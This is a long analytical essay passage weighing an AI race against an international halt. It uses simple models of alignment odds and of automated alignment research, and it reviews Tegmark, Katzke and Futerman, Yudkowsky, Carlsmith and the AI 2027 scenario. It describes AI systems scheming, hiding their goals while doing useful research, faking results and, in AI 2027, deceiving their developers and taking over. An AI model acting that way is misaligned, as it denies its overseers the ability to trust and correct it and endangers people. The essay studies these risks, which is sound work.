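His 2023 estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of disaster wasn't specifically about a race. But if it roughly means that *a* is between 0.75 and 0.9, he should prefer racing unless a halt has at least a 38 to 60% chance of success. Someone who puts *a* at 0.25 could also be reasoning well, and should seek a halt if it has even a 7% chance of success.

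The result also depends on how much a country gives up by negotiating. The model assumes that a failed attempt at a halt cuts the country's chance of winning from 80% to 50%. But a country can negotiate while keeping its chips, its researchers and most of its lead. If a failed attempt lowered that chance by only 10 percentage points, the confidence needed for racing would rise from 0.33 to 0.60 when *h* is 0.1, and from 0.67 to 0.88 when *h* is 0.3. The case for trying to negotiate is therefore much stronger than the case for slowing down before there is an agreement.

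### If racing makes alignment less likely

So far, we have assumed that *a* is the same whether the country races now or tries for a halt first. But almost everyone in this debate thinks hurrying makes alignment harder.

In the model, *a* should be the chance of aligning superintelligence during a race. If careful developers with plenty of time would have an 80% chance, and a race cuts that by a quarter, *a* is 0.6. When a halt has a 30% chance of succeeding, an *a* of 0.8 would be high enough to justify racing, but 0.6 is not. An advocate of racing therefore has to be optimistic about solving alignment on a schedule that the rival helps to set, not just about solving it eventually.

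The value of *a* may also differ between racing now and racing later. Failed talks might still delay both sides by a year or two, which alignment researchers could use. But Aschenbrenner and Amodei would expect a late race at even odds to be the most dangerous kind, because neither side would have a lead it could use to work on safety. The table shows how a small change in either direction moves the break-even value of *a* for racing now.

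| Chance of a halt (*h*) | Same *a* in both races | *a* is 10% higher in the late race | *a* is 10% lower in the late race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

A larger effect can reverse the result even when a halt is impossible. Suppose *a* is 0.6 in an immediate race and 0.8 after a delay. Racing now is worth 0.516, and racing later at even odds is worth 0.52. The country does slightly better by waiting, even though it gives up most of its advantage and gains no treaty.

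The same arithmetic supports Amodei's preference for slowing the rival over speeding up. Raising the chance of winning from 80% to 90% makes racing worth 0.93*a* instead of 0.86*a*. If *a* starts at 0.6, the country gains only if *a* stays above about 0.555. A country that gets those 10 points by moving faster can easily push *a* below that level. If it gets them through export controls, it may lose nothing, unless the controls make China less willing to agree to a halt.

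This also limits how far anyone who accepts the danger should push the race. Once a country is well ahead, it gains little from extending its lead unless it uses the extra time for alignment.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, replied to Amodei's entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024), objecting most to the phrase "scaling quickly". He wrote that if the West follows this strategy, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a suicide race because both sides lose if either crosses the finish line, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race is better off than the loser.

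This argument depends entirely on Tegmark's claim that developers will probably build AGI before anyone knows how to align or control it. In the model's terms, he thinks *a* is close to zero. Winning would then be worth almost nothing, so there is little reason to fear giving up the chance to win. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He wouldn't accept commercial secrecy as a reason for a company to withhold its plan, because a company that lost the race would much prefer its competitor's AGI to be under control.

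Tegmark proposed that countries develop "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals, as fast as they like. Each country would set binding safety standards for its own companies, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its developers could show that it met them. He wants quantitative standards, like those requiring jet engines to fail less than 0.0001% of the time per hour and nuclear reactors to have a meltdown risk below 0.0001% per year. Once the United States and China had each set standards out of self-interest, they could make their rules consistent and press other countries to adopt them.

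These standards require far more confidence than the level that could justify racing in the model. A country might rationally race with a one-in-three chance of destroying itself because it thinks its other options are worse, but no regulator would approve an aircraft on that basis.

One reader of the post objected that Tegmark had defined tool AI as controllable, so his proposal amounted to building AI safely without saying how. Another asked whether OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model released the month before, would count as tool AI. A third warned that a tool good enough at programming could help someone build AI that wasn't a tool. Tegmark answered that developers would have to show that their systems were controllable. He added that reasonable standards would presumably ban unrestricted superhuman assistants but allow more limited ones.

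A defender of racing can better reply that Tegmark's plan depends on other people sharing his estimate of *a*. A government that thinks AGI will almost certainly escape its control has no reason to build it, whatever its rivals do. But a government that thinks the chance of success is 50% may still see AGI as worth pursuing, and American safety standards would not remove that incentive. If such a government is determined to build AGI, America can't avoid the danger by staying out of the race.

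Amodei gave ChinaTalk a version of this reply, without naming Tegmark. He said the arguments for catastrophe were suggestive enough to worry him, but not nearly strong enough to make two competing superpowers give up the technology or pause. He thought really convincing evidence might change this, and told people who wanted a pause that producing it should be their "number one task". He had also heard that American officials who tried to discuss AI safety with China found little interest. Tegmark, by contrast, thought China's leaders seemed more concerned about extinction than Western ones, though one of his readers considered the evidence for that fairly weak.

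Amodei's reply describes well how governments behave, but it is weaker as a reason to race because it concerns what would persuade other people rather than whether the danger is real. Waiting for proof is risky if the proof is a system that has already escaped control. A government that races while it waits for proof also gives its rival another reason to race.

The reader who doubted Tegmark's evidence about China also thought the dispute depended on whether people feared extinction more than permanent dictatorship. Someone who expects Chinese AI to bring a permanent dictatorship might set the value of a rival's win at 0 instead of 0.3. In the model, this makes racing slightly more attractive. When *h* is 0.3, the required *a* falls from 0.67 to 0.60. Tegmark replied that even someone who feared dictatorship much more than extinction should not build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling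 it. He said both countries could keep developing powerful tools, protected by their nuclear deterrents.

### The Manhattan Trap

Tegmark thinks alignment will probably fail. Corin Katzke, of the research organization Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman, of the University of Oxford, take no position on whether it will. They accept two assumptions that advocates of racing usually make, but argue that these are reasons not to race. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

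Katzke and Futerman first consider war. If American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centers and chip factories, hoping that a limited attack would not bring full retaliation. Better security wouldn't remove this danger, because China would have more reason to attack if it couldn't keep up by stealing American research.

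They see only three ways that the United States could race without a serious risk of war:

- China might not understand how important superintelligence is, but then America has no need to race.
- America might keep its progress secret, which is unlikely for a project that needs so much electricity and so many chips.
- China might think it has a good chance of winning, but then the race must be very close.

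The last possibility is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who both want America to be far enough ahead to spend several months on safety. Katzke and Futerman suggest that China might tolerate the race only while America doesn't have that lead.

They also argue that a system able to defeat the world's strongest militaries would be exceptionally dangerous if it escaped control, and especially likely to escape. To give a decisive advantage, AI would have to improve so quickly that no rival could catch up or intervene in time. Control methods that worked on one generation might then fail on a much more capable one, and researchers would have very little time to invent new ones. In the model, the assumption that AI gives a decisive advantage therefore makes winning very valuable but also lowers *a*.

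Finally, Katzke and Futerman argue that success could destroy what America was racing to protect. The few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over China, and a project built quickly and in secret would give the public little say in how they used it. If this risk lowers the value of an American victory from 1 to 0.7, racing in the model is worth 0.62*a*. When a halt has a 30% chance, racing is then no better than seeking one, even if alignment is certain.

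The best defense of racing is probably to weaken the assumption that superintelligence will be militarily decisive. A one-in-four chance that it will be might be enough to make a country want to be first, but not enough to make its rival risk a nuclear war to stop it. A country could also pull ahead gradually, over several years, with more time to correct mistakes. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this possibility but consider it less likely to produce a decisive advantage, because rivals would notice and could copy the technology or interfere.

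This reply weakens the case for racing, because if the advantage is uncertain or slow to arrive, coming second is less disastrous and there is less reason to hurry. Aschenbrenner in particular can't easily use it, since he argues that a lead of months could be decisive.

He could answer the point about control differently. The intelligence explosion that leaves people so little time would also supply millions of automated alignment researchers. If they are trustworthy and effective, alignment could progress rapidly along with capabilities. But this defense depends entirely on automated alignment research, which is a lot to expect from a technology nobody had yet built.

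### Whether both sides would keep an agreement

Advocates of racing often say that a halt would fail because each side would do better by cheating, whatever the other did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the race is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to stop if the other stops, and races only because it expects the other to race.

They illustrate this with made-up payoffs. If both countries stop, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, but the argument only works this way round.)

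Let *p* be the chance that the other country keeps the agreement. Stopping is worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Stopping is better whenever *p* is above 1/9 (about 11%). This is why Katzke and Futerman say that inspections could be far from perfect and still make an agreement hold.

A defender of racing should dispute the payoffs. If superintelligence is decisive, a country that stops while its rival builds it may lose its independence. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that being at an adversary's mercy is among the worst outcomes for a state, so scoring it only one point below a mutual race looks too generous. If that outcome scores −20 instead of 0, a country should keep the agreement only if it is at least 72% sure that the other will. That level of confidence may still be achievable, but it would require much better inspections.

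Katzke and Futerman accept that a government may race even when it knows the danger. In their example, the United States is 90% confident that it can control superintelligence, sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, and considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction. The United States then chooses to build, because building carries a 10% chance of disaster, compared with 20% for holding back.

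In the same example, the government should hold back if inspections under an agreement cut the chance that China builds superintelligence from 20% to 5%. Even without an agreement, it should hold back if its confidence in controlling superintelligence fell below 80%.

According to research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that Katzke and Futerman discuss, arms control usually fails because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating also see enough to threaten a country's security. This would be a serious obstacle to a treaty covering all military AI, since the same models can have both military and civilian uses. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty on superintelligence alone would be easier to verify. Training superintelligence would take enormous data centers, which satellites can see, and countries would not yet depend on it for anything else. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring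 devices on chips could help detect violations.

This is probably the most vulnerable part of their case. They concede in a footnote that verification would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing power. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to greatly reduce the computing power that training needs, which could let a country use its ordinary commercial data centers. Inspectors would then have to judge what the computers were doing. An agreement would be easier to verify if it began before countries had such capable automated researchers.

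Yet the incentive to cheat also depends on alignment. In the earlier model, a halt is worth 0.9 to each side. A country that secretly builds superintelligence while its rival honors the agreement gets 1 if the system is aligned and 0 if it isn't, or *a* on average. If *a* is below 0.9, the country does better to keep the agreement as long as its rival does, which is Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Cheating is the better choice if *a* is above 0.9, and the result is the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing describe.

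However, both governments would act on what they believed *a* to be, so an agreement could fail because one government wrongly thought its researchers had solved alignment.

*Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a later post by Tegmark, describes a camp that wants to "race to superintelligence safely", typically because its members consider superintelligence inevitable. Anyone who believes that has set *h* to zero and needs very little confidence in alignment to prefer racing to the alternatives. They still have good reason to care about *a*, because it determines whether winning is worth anything.

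## Why critics expect alignment to fall behind capabilities

Many people who put the chance of aligning superintelligence during a race close to zero think alignment is possible but expect it to take longer than building superintelligence. Automated researchers could shorten both jobs, but if they shorten them equally, superintelligence would still be built before alignment is solved.

### A deadline and only one try

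In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), listed the "lethalities" that led him to expect AGI to kill everyone. He didn't claim that any of these problems was impossible to solve in principle. He thought that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that really work, could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he expected developers to have neither a century to work out those ideas nor the chance to learn from repeated failures.

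The deadline exists because there are many developers. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. Holding back gains the leader only the time until someone less careful catches up. He thought that even an agreement among all the leading developers would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in chips and algorithms stopped everywhere.

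Developers get only one try at aligning a system powerful enough to kill everyone, because if it is misaligned, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. They can practice on weaker systems, but Yudkowsky expected many of the worst problems to appear only in dangerous ones. He also expected a rapid rise in capability to break several safety methods at about the same time.

OpenAI published its first plan for automating alignment research later that year. If AI systems could do decades of alignment research in a year or two, the deadline might not matter. But Leike accepted that such a system could also do capabilities research. Critics therefore worried that AI would become useful for alignment only when it was also speeding up the capabilities research that alignment had to keep up with.

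Alignment would also start far behind. In 2023, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* cited an estimate of 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers and gave a guess of at least 100,000 machine learning researchers.

### When alignment comes first

Suppose that alignment needs W_A more years of research at the pace of human researchers, and superintelligence needs W_C. Automation multiplies the speed of alignment research by s_A and the speed of capabilities research by s_C. Alignment comes first only if

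W_A ÷ s_A < W_C ÷ s_C

If alignment needs twice as much work as superintelligence, automation has to speed it up by more than twice as much.

If solving alignment would take 20 years and building superintelligence would take 10, automation that makes both kinds of research ten times faster cuts these to two years and one year, so superintelligence still comes first. To solve alignment first, a developer has to stop making its AI more capable for a year while alignment research continues. A developer with a two-year lead can do this and still be a year ahead, but one with a two-month lead will lose it with ten months of alignment research still to do.

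| Speed-up of alignment | Speed-up of capabilities | Time to alignment | Time to superintelligence | Length of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 10 times | 10 times | 2 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| 5 times | 10 times | 4 years | 1 year | 3 years |
| 20 times | 10 times | 1 year | 1 year | None |

If automation speeds up alignment only fivefold, even a two-year lead is a year too short.

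The table also partly supports Aschenbrenner. Equal speed-ups don't change which field finishes first, but they cut the required pause from ten years to one, and a country might have a one-year lead. He and Amodei both talked about spending six months of a lead on safety. At a tenfold speed-up, six months is enough if superintelligence needs 10 years of human research and alignment needs no more than 15.

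Nobody knows how much work alignment (W_A) or capabilities (W_C) will require. Yudkowsky discussed a century of alignment work with unlimited retries, while OpenAI's Superalignment team gave itself four years, though it was counting on help from AI.

The length of the lead can also change. If a rival two years behind has to build its own automated researchers, it will probably stay about two years behind. But if it steals the leader's, as Aschenbrenner feared, it can do two years of ordinary research in less than two and a half months.

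### When to pause

The tenfold speed-up in the example is constant, but automated researchers would probably keep improving. Simon Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, uses a simple model in which AI systems improve at a rate proportional to how good they already are at AI research, so progress is exponential. He acknowledges that the model leaves out possible bottlenecks such as slow experiments, limited data and ideas becoming harder to find.

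Exponential progress makes the timing of a pause very important. Suppose that alignment and capabilities research both start at human speed and double in speed every four months. Superintelligence then arrives after about 18 months, when research is about 22 times as fast as at the start. A developer that pauses just before this point has ten years of alignment work left at human speed, which its automated researchers can finish in five and a half months. If it pauses after only 12 months, its researchers are eight times as fast as people, and the remaining alignment work takes them just over two years.

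This is the best argument for Aschenbrenner's advice to hurry now and slow down later, but the advice requires the developer to stop at the last safe moment. Research is so fast by then that stopping two weeks late means another ten months' worth of ordinary progress in capabilities. The developer also has to trust alignment research done by almost superintelligent systems. Someone who doubts that the developer could do either should prefer an earlier and much longer pause, which would require a large lead or an agreement.

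### Which field gains more from automation

Lermen expects automation to speed up capabilities more than alignment because, as he and Aschenbrenner both point out, progress in capabilities is easier to measure. An automated researcher can try thousands of changes to a model and keep those that raise its score on a test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the best publicly reported model solved around 20% when the benchmark came out in 2024. By early 2026, several models could solve more than 85%.

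Alignment research has fewer good tests than capabilities research does. Researchers want to know whether a model is honest, avoids seeking power and would let people correct it, but these properties are hard to define and harder to score. Lermen adds that alignment raises conceptual questions that capabilities research doesn't, such as what a system should do when two people it is supposed to obey give it conflicting instructions.

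The contrast is real, but capabilities tests are less reliable than he suggests when he says that models can't fake high performance on them. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Some parts of alignment can also be measured. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports progress on ten specific faults, but warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

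Shortages of chips and data could also slow capabilities research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5, although some of the researchers regarded the shortage of computing power as an engineering problem that developers could overcome. If this shortage limited capabilities research to a fivefold speed-up while alignment research became ten times faster, both jobs in the example would take two years.

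That would help only if alignment research could be done with fewer chips, and some of it can't. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* cites Anthropic's attempt to identify the features, or internal concepts, of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic thought finding all of them with its methods at the time would take far more computing power than it took to train the model. A company that gave its safety team a million automated researchers but few chips might not speed up this kind of work much.

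In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith takes some comfort that other fields also struggle to evaluate AI's work. The same difficulty can slow the automation of capabilities research. Companies that want to automate other valuable work will also work hard to solve it, and alignment researchers could then use their methods. But he warns that these methods might come too late, after an intelligence explosion has used up most of the time for alignment research.

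To focus on other questions, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) assumes that people will solve alignment, but it suggests that misalignment itself may slow capabilities, because developers can't make good use of automated researchers they can't control. If so, some of the work in W_A is also part of W_C, and a company that neglects alignment slows itself down.

This is probably true of faults that get in the way of the work, such as faking experimental results, which a developer has a commercial reason to fix. But a system that is scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own) may do excellent capabilities research so that its developer keeps using it. The developer could reach superintelligence without noticing anything to fix.

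### Moving AI labor to alignment

Alignment and capabilities research don't have to speed up equally, because a developer decides what its automated researchers work on. Leike's argument that the smaller field would gain more is especially strong if there are about 300 alignment researchers and 100,000 capabilities researchers. If each field received the equivalent of another 100,000 researchers, the capabilities workforce would double and the alignment workforce would grow more than 300-fold.

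Suppose that a developer's automated researchers could make one field progress 20 times faster if they all worked on it, and that the speed-up is proportional to the number of researchers. Dividing them equally between alignment and capabilities speeds up each field tenfold, as in the earlier example. If the developer instead assigns two-thirds to alignment, alignment and superintelligence both take 18 months. It can also finish both in 18 months by dividing the researchers equally for a year, then pausing capabilities research and assigning them all to alignment for six months. This pause is half as long as the one in the earlier example because the capabilities researchers help with alignment.

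Assigning all the automated researchers to alignment during a pause also helps if AI is only half as good at alignment research as at capabilities research. After a year of equal division, 15 human years of alignment research are left, which would take all the automated researchers another 18 months. A two-year lead is long enough for this, but not for the three-year pause in the table. In practice, a second million researchers would probably add less than the first, so the pause would have to be longer than 18 months.

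If a rival gives alignment only a tenth of its automated researchers, it reaches superintelligence in less than seven months, while the careful developer takes 18. The careful developer therefore needs a lead of more than 11 months to avoid losing. If it has several rivals, the one that cares least about alignment determines how long that lead must be.

*Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* asks whether companies would use human-level AI for alignment at all, or mostly to advance capabilities. OpenAI reportedly refused to give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, which is a bad sign. Companies might behave differently once they saw superintelligence coming, but pressure from rivals would also be strongest then.

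*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, from Carlsmith's talk at Anthropic, distinguishes automating alignment research safely from doing enough of it. Carlsmith focused on safety. A company could learn to automate the research safely and still do too little of it, if it used its trustworthy researchers for other work.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, a developer faces this choice with very little time. By September 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has a system, Agent-4, that makes about a year's progress on algorithms every week. A Chinese company is about two months behind. OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, and a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using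 it.

In the race ending, the committee fears losing to China, so it keeps using Agent-4 with some quick fixes. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4's own goals. People trust this successor with more and more of the economy and the armed forces, and a few years later AI kills nearly everyone.

In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers, who find proof that Agent-4 has been deceiving the company. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and returns to older systems. The government gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American competitors, which helps it stay ahead while it builds new systems whose reasoning people can read. The company eventually aligns a superintelligence, though this leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

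In the earlier example, alignment needed ten more years of human research than superintelligence did. At 50 times human speed, ten years of research takes about two and a half months, only slightly longer than OpenBrain's lead. But OpenBrain gets this speed from Agent-4, the system it can no longer trust. If it shuts Agent-4 down, it has to do alignment research with slower systems and needs much more time. In the story, it gets that time with its competitors' chips.

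The scenario's outcomes depend on assumptions about how difficult alignment would be, when the safety team would notice the problem and how fast China would move, so they aren't evidence that a pause would work or that racing would fail. With a faster Chinese company, the slowdown ending could have been a story about Chinese superintelligence.

### Automating alignment earlier

A developer would need less of a lead if AI became good at alignment research first. In the example, suppose alignment research gets its tenfold speed-up while capabilities research still moves at human speed. After a little over 13 months, both fields would have about nine years of work left at human speed. Capabilities research could then speed up tenfold too, and the two would finish together without a pause.

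In *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work*, Lermen argues that AI is more likely to become useful for capabilities research before it becomes useful for alignment research. Developers already use it to speed up calculations, design chips and produce training data, all of which help capabilities. He points out that human researchers have also made faster progress on capabilities than on alignment.

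One reader replied that if alignment will lag by default, people should start automating alignment research as soon as possible. The reader suggested building tools that help researchers find mistakes faster, and thought this would do little to speed up capabilities because companies were already automating capabilities research as fast as they could. This is a good argument against leaving alignment until AI is better. But such tools probably can't produce a 13-month head start, because most tools that make AI better at alignment research also make it better at research in general.

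To get the full head start, a company with a system that could speed up capabilities research tenfold would have to go more than a year without using it for that purpose. It would give up the same thing as a company that pauses, only earlier. A company under less pressure could at least pay in advance for safety tests, reviewers and well-defined alignment problems, so that it could put automated researchers to useful work as soon as it had them.

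### How much work alignment needs

If alignment needed only ten years of human research instead of 20, speeding up alignment and capabilities research equally would be enough. Much of the disagreement about racing concerns how much research alignment needs, and whether AI systems can do the difficult part of it at all.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued in Chapter 11 of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people can't just direct AI to solve the alignment problem for them. They think AI could help with some interpretability research, but that this wouldn't solve the problem. Even if researchers could see that a system was planning to take over, they might not know how to build one that wasn't.

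Some critics write that aligning superintelligence would take an AI "smart enough to exceed humanity's geniuses", which nobody could trust until someone had already solved alignment. According to the supplement passage quoted in *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, solutions tend to involve understanding much more about intelligence itself. Scientists have made only a little progress on that in seventy years.

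If they are right, s_A stays close to 1 on the work that matters for as long as AI is safe to use. In the example, alignment would still take 20 years and superintelligence would take one, so capabilities research would have to stop for 19 years. No plausible lead over China is that long. This helps explain why MIRI wants a moratorium lasting decades and sees so little value in winning the race.

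*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replies that alignment doesn't need a superhuman genius, and that AI agents would probably be enough if people could trust them with machine-learning research projects lasting about a year. Developers might run thousands of these agents together. Each generation would then align a slightly more capable one, as in Leike's plan.

The post also explains how an agent that can only manage 12-month projects could train one to do 24-month projects. Several agents could work together to grade the new one. Or they could ask it to forecast past events without seeing the outcomes, then look up the outcomes to grade forecasts they couldn't have made themselves.

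One critic of the post supposed that each generation of AI systems has a 98% chance of passing on its alignment to the next. Alignment would then have about an 82% chance of surviving ten generations and about a 36% chance of surviving 50. This assumes that nobody repairs mistakes, which is too pessimistic if later systems can find faults in earlier ones. But a system that had learned to hide its goals might also design its successor to hide them, and then the repairs would never happen.

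The same critic argued that new capabilities bring new kinds of alignment problems. Stopping a chatbot from inventing facts doesn't do much to stop it from flattering people. Software companies keep fixing security holes while adding features that create new ones. If alignment works this way, W_A grows as AI becomes more capable, and research on current systems may complete less of the necessary work than it seems to. The author expected the labor available for oversight to grow with AI's capabilities, but that labor would help only if developers used it for oversight.

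The disagreement also concerns the first generation. Critics raised much the same objection as Filan, that an agent people could trust with a year of alignment research would already be most of a solution. The author considered it an open question whether early human-level systems would scheme, and didn't see why a system that followed instructions on its training projects would stop following them on very similar ones. That is a reasonable answer to the book's near-certainty, but a much weaker basis for racing, because a company would be relying on the open question turning out favorably.

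The post estimates that a year of automated research might equal more than ten years of human research. The earlier example had about the same speed-up, and ten years of research was only half the work. The author acknowledges that AI may not compress research in which each step depends on the last, and suggests that AI systems might help arrange a short domestic or international pause. Even in this optimistic account, alignment may need some extra time.

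The philosopher Will MacAskill also criticized the book in the review that prompted Lermen's post. He argued that sudden large jumps in intelligence now look unlikely, so there should be a period when people can use vast amounts of AI labor to align the next generation of AI. Lermen replied that slow progress would create such a period but would not ensure that AI was good at alignment research by then, or that companies would use it for that research.

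Lermen expects AI to make progress on parts of interpretability but to get stuck on deeper questions, such as how to guarantee that a system will accept correction. He compares alignment to digging through sand that may have bedrock under it. Enough workers with shovels will eventually clear the sand, but a million more won't help if they hit bedrock.

Aschenbrenner is optimistic partly because he sees so many easy problems to work on, but even he writes in *Situational Awareness* that the easy experimental work will get people only "part of the way". Fast progress on the easy problems is little evidence of how long the rest will take.

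One reader agreed with Lermen's conclusion but thought he had missed the best argument for it, which is that skilled people would have to spend a lot of time separating good alignment research from research that only looked good. The reader guessed that this might keep automation from speeding up the field more than threefold. At that rate, alignment in the example would take six years and eight months, so even a five-year lead wouldn't be enough.

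MacAskill doesn't rely on AI labor alone. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes him as putting the risk of an AI takeover at something like 1 to 40% and wanting to try nearly everything that might help, including ways to slow the intelligence explosion. So someone can reject Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence and still think automated alignment research will need more time than a race allows.

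The most tempting reply for a company in a hurry is to hope that alignment will be easy, because then it doesn't have to give up any capabilities research. But the company still has to know how much alignment work is left. Its own researchers will make that estimate, perhaps with help from the systems they are trying to align, while its executives hope for a low number. If the estimate is wrong, the company may not find out until after its only chance to get alignment right.

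### Whether more capable AI is what alignment lacks

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that a lack of AI capability is not the main obstacle to solving alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as the main obstacle, and so do OpenAI's planners, although the two groups disagree about how capable an AI would have to be.

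The paper argues against what it calls the "big" claim about automated alignment research. This is the claim that a shortage of capability holds back alignment research, so the research will speed up as AI becomes more capable and more dangerous. In the inequality, s_A would rise more or less automatically with s_C. Some researchers and forecasters have concluded that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

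*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* argues that the main barriers are structural, and that useful automated alignment research depends on building institutional capacity. A smarter model doesn't provide that capacity by itself. The Superalignment team's shortage of chips is one such barrier. A better automated researcher might even have made the shortage worse by giving OpenAI another profitable use for the same chips.

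Even small institutional delays would make it impossible to finish the 20 years of alignment work in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. Suppose 10% of the work has to move at human speed because it consists of things like outside reviews, negotiations over computing power and decisions about which evidence is good enough. That part takes two years even if AI does the rest instantly. To finish in 12 months, it could make up no more than 5% of the work, or 2.5% to finish in 6 months.

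David Demitri Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, also thinks AI's growing ability to run experiments won't be enough, but for a different reason. He says the main bottleneck is turning vague worries about AI into precise questions and deciding which ones matter. In March 2026, he thought AI was unlikely to replace human judgment in this work within 18 months. Two of the researchers Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed made a similar point about AI research in general. They expected AI to produce plenty of ideas but have more trouble telling the good ones from the bad.

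More capable models might eventually remove Africa's bottleneck, but they would help less at a company that won't give its safety researchers enough chips, or where nobody has the authority to stop a training run.

The best reply to the ICML paper is that companies can build institutions before the critical period begins. They could reserve chips for alignment, train reviewers, give outsiders access to their models and agree in advance on what would make them stop. If this reduced the share of the work that has to be done at human speed from 10% to 2%, that part would take less than five months instead of two years. More capable AI could then speed up the rest, much as the "big" claim predicts.

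But if this reply is right, alignment research won't speed up automatically as AI improves. Companies would have to prepare for the speedup years ahead, while their rivals spent the same money and chips on capabilities. They already have most of the institutions they need for capabilities research, because building those helped them compete.

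## Whether people can trust alignment research done by AI

However fast automated researchers work, they can help only if people can tell sound alignment research from research that merely looks sound, or have another good reason to trust their work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written the fullest defense of trying to meet that condition, in a series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem. The two most relevant essays date from March and April 2025. He was working at Anthropic by the time he wrote a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, but he spoke only for himself.

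### A milestone short of superintelligence

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) argued that people should "try extremely hard" to use AI labor on the alignment problem, so that safety could keep up with automated capabilities research. He also wanted AI to speed up risk assessment and coordination among developers and governments.

His plan depends on what *AI for AI safety* calls a "sweet spot", a period when AI systems can help a great deal with safety but can't yet overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He wasn't sure that such a period would come, or that it would last long if it did.

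In April, Carlsmith said he wanted developers to reach a milestone that he called, borrowing Leike's term, an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). This is an AI system that safely performs every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. An aligned superintelligence could do that too, so reaching the milestone can't be harder than aligning superintelligence, and it may be much easier. And if people could have aligned superintelligence by themselves, they could also do it with the help of such systems, probably sooner.

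This makes the milestone a better target than aligning superintelligence directly, but people might not be able to reach it, and reaching it might not be enough. Carlsmith accepts that even unlimited expert-level research might not solve the problem. In that case, people would have to give up on superintelligence or find a way to enhance human researchers, for example by copying human brains into software.

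Carlsmith sees several ways to miss the milestone. AI systems might be capable of expert-level research and still not produce it, because people can't evaluate their work well enough or because the systems are scheming. Alignment is also a young field, with few experts and examples for AI to learn from. A developer that does reach the milestone can still run out of time, or devote too little money and computing power to automated research. Carlsmith has no "fancy responses" to these practical problems. Developers have to do the work and make the time, so he considers restraint in developing AI capabilities extremely important even if automation succeeds.

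### Judging the work and judging the worker

People can evaluate research by examining the work itself or how it was produced, and they usually do both. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because of the details and partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented them. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be very weak evidence, because a superintelligence could have invented the details.

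When scientists review a colleague's work, they assume that the colleague is mostly trying to get the right answer, so they look for honest mistakes. They have less reason to assume this about an AI system that developers have trained to win approval. It might tell reviewers what they already believe, or cheat in a way they don't notice. Someone who can judge a human expert's paper may therefore be unable to judge an equally impressive paper by an AI.

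People also disagree about alignment research done by humans. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that effective altruists spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. In Yudkowsky's view, both men were honest, and people still couldn't tell who was right. He expected them to do worse at judging AI systems that might be lying.

AI assistants could help reviewers, but Carlsmith doubts that their help would always be enough. He imagines a crowd of ordinary online workers trying to judge a new result in string theory. Even if they divided the paper into small pieces and listened to AI systems debate it, they might not understand enough to judge it. The problem is easier at his milestone, because experts would be judging expert-level work.

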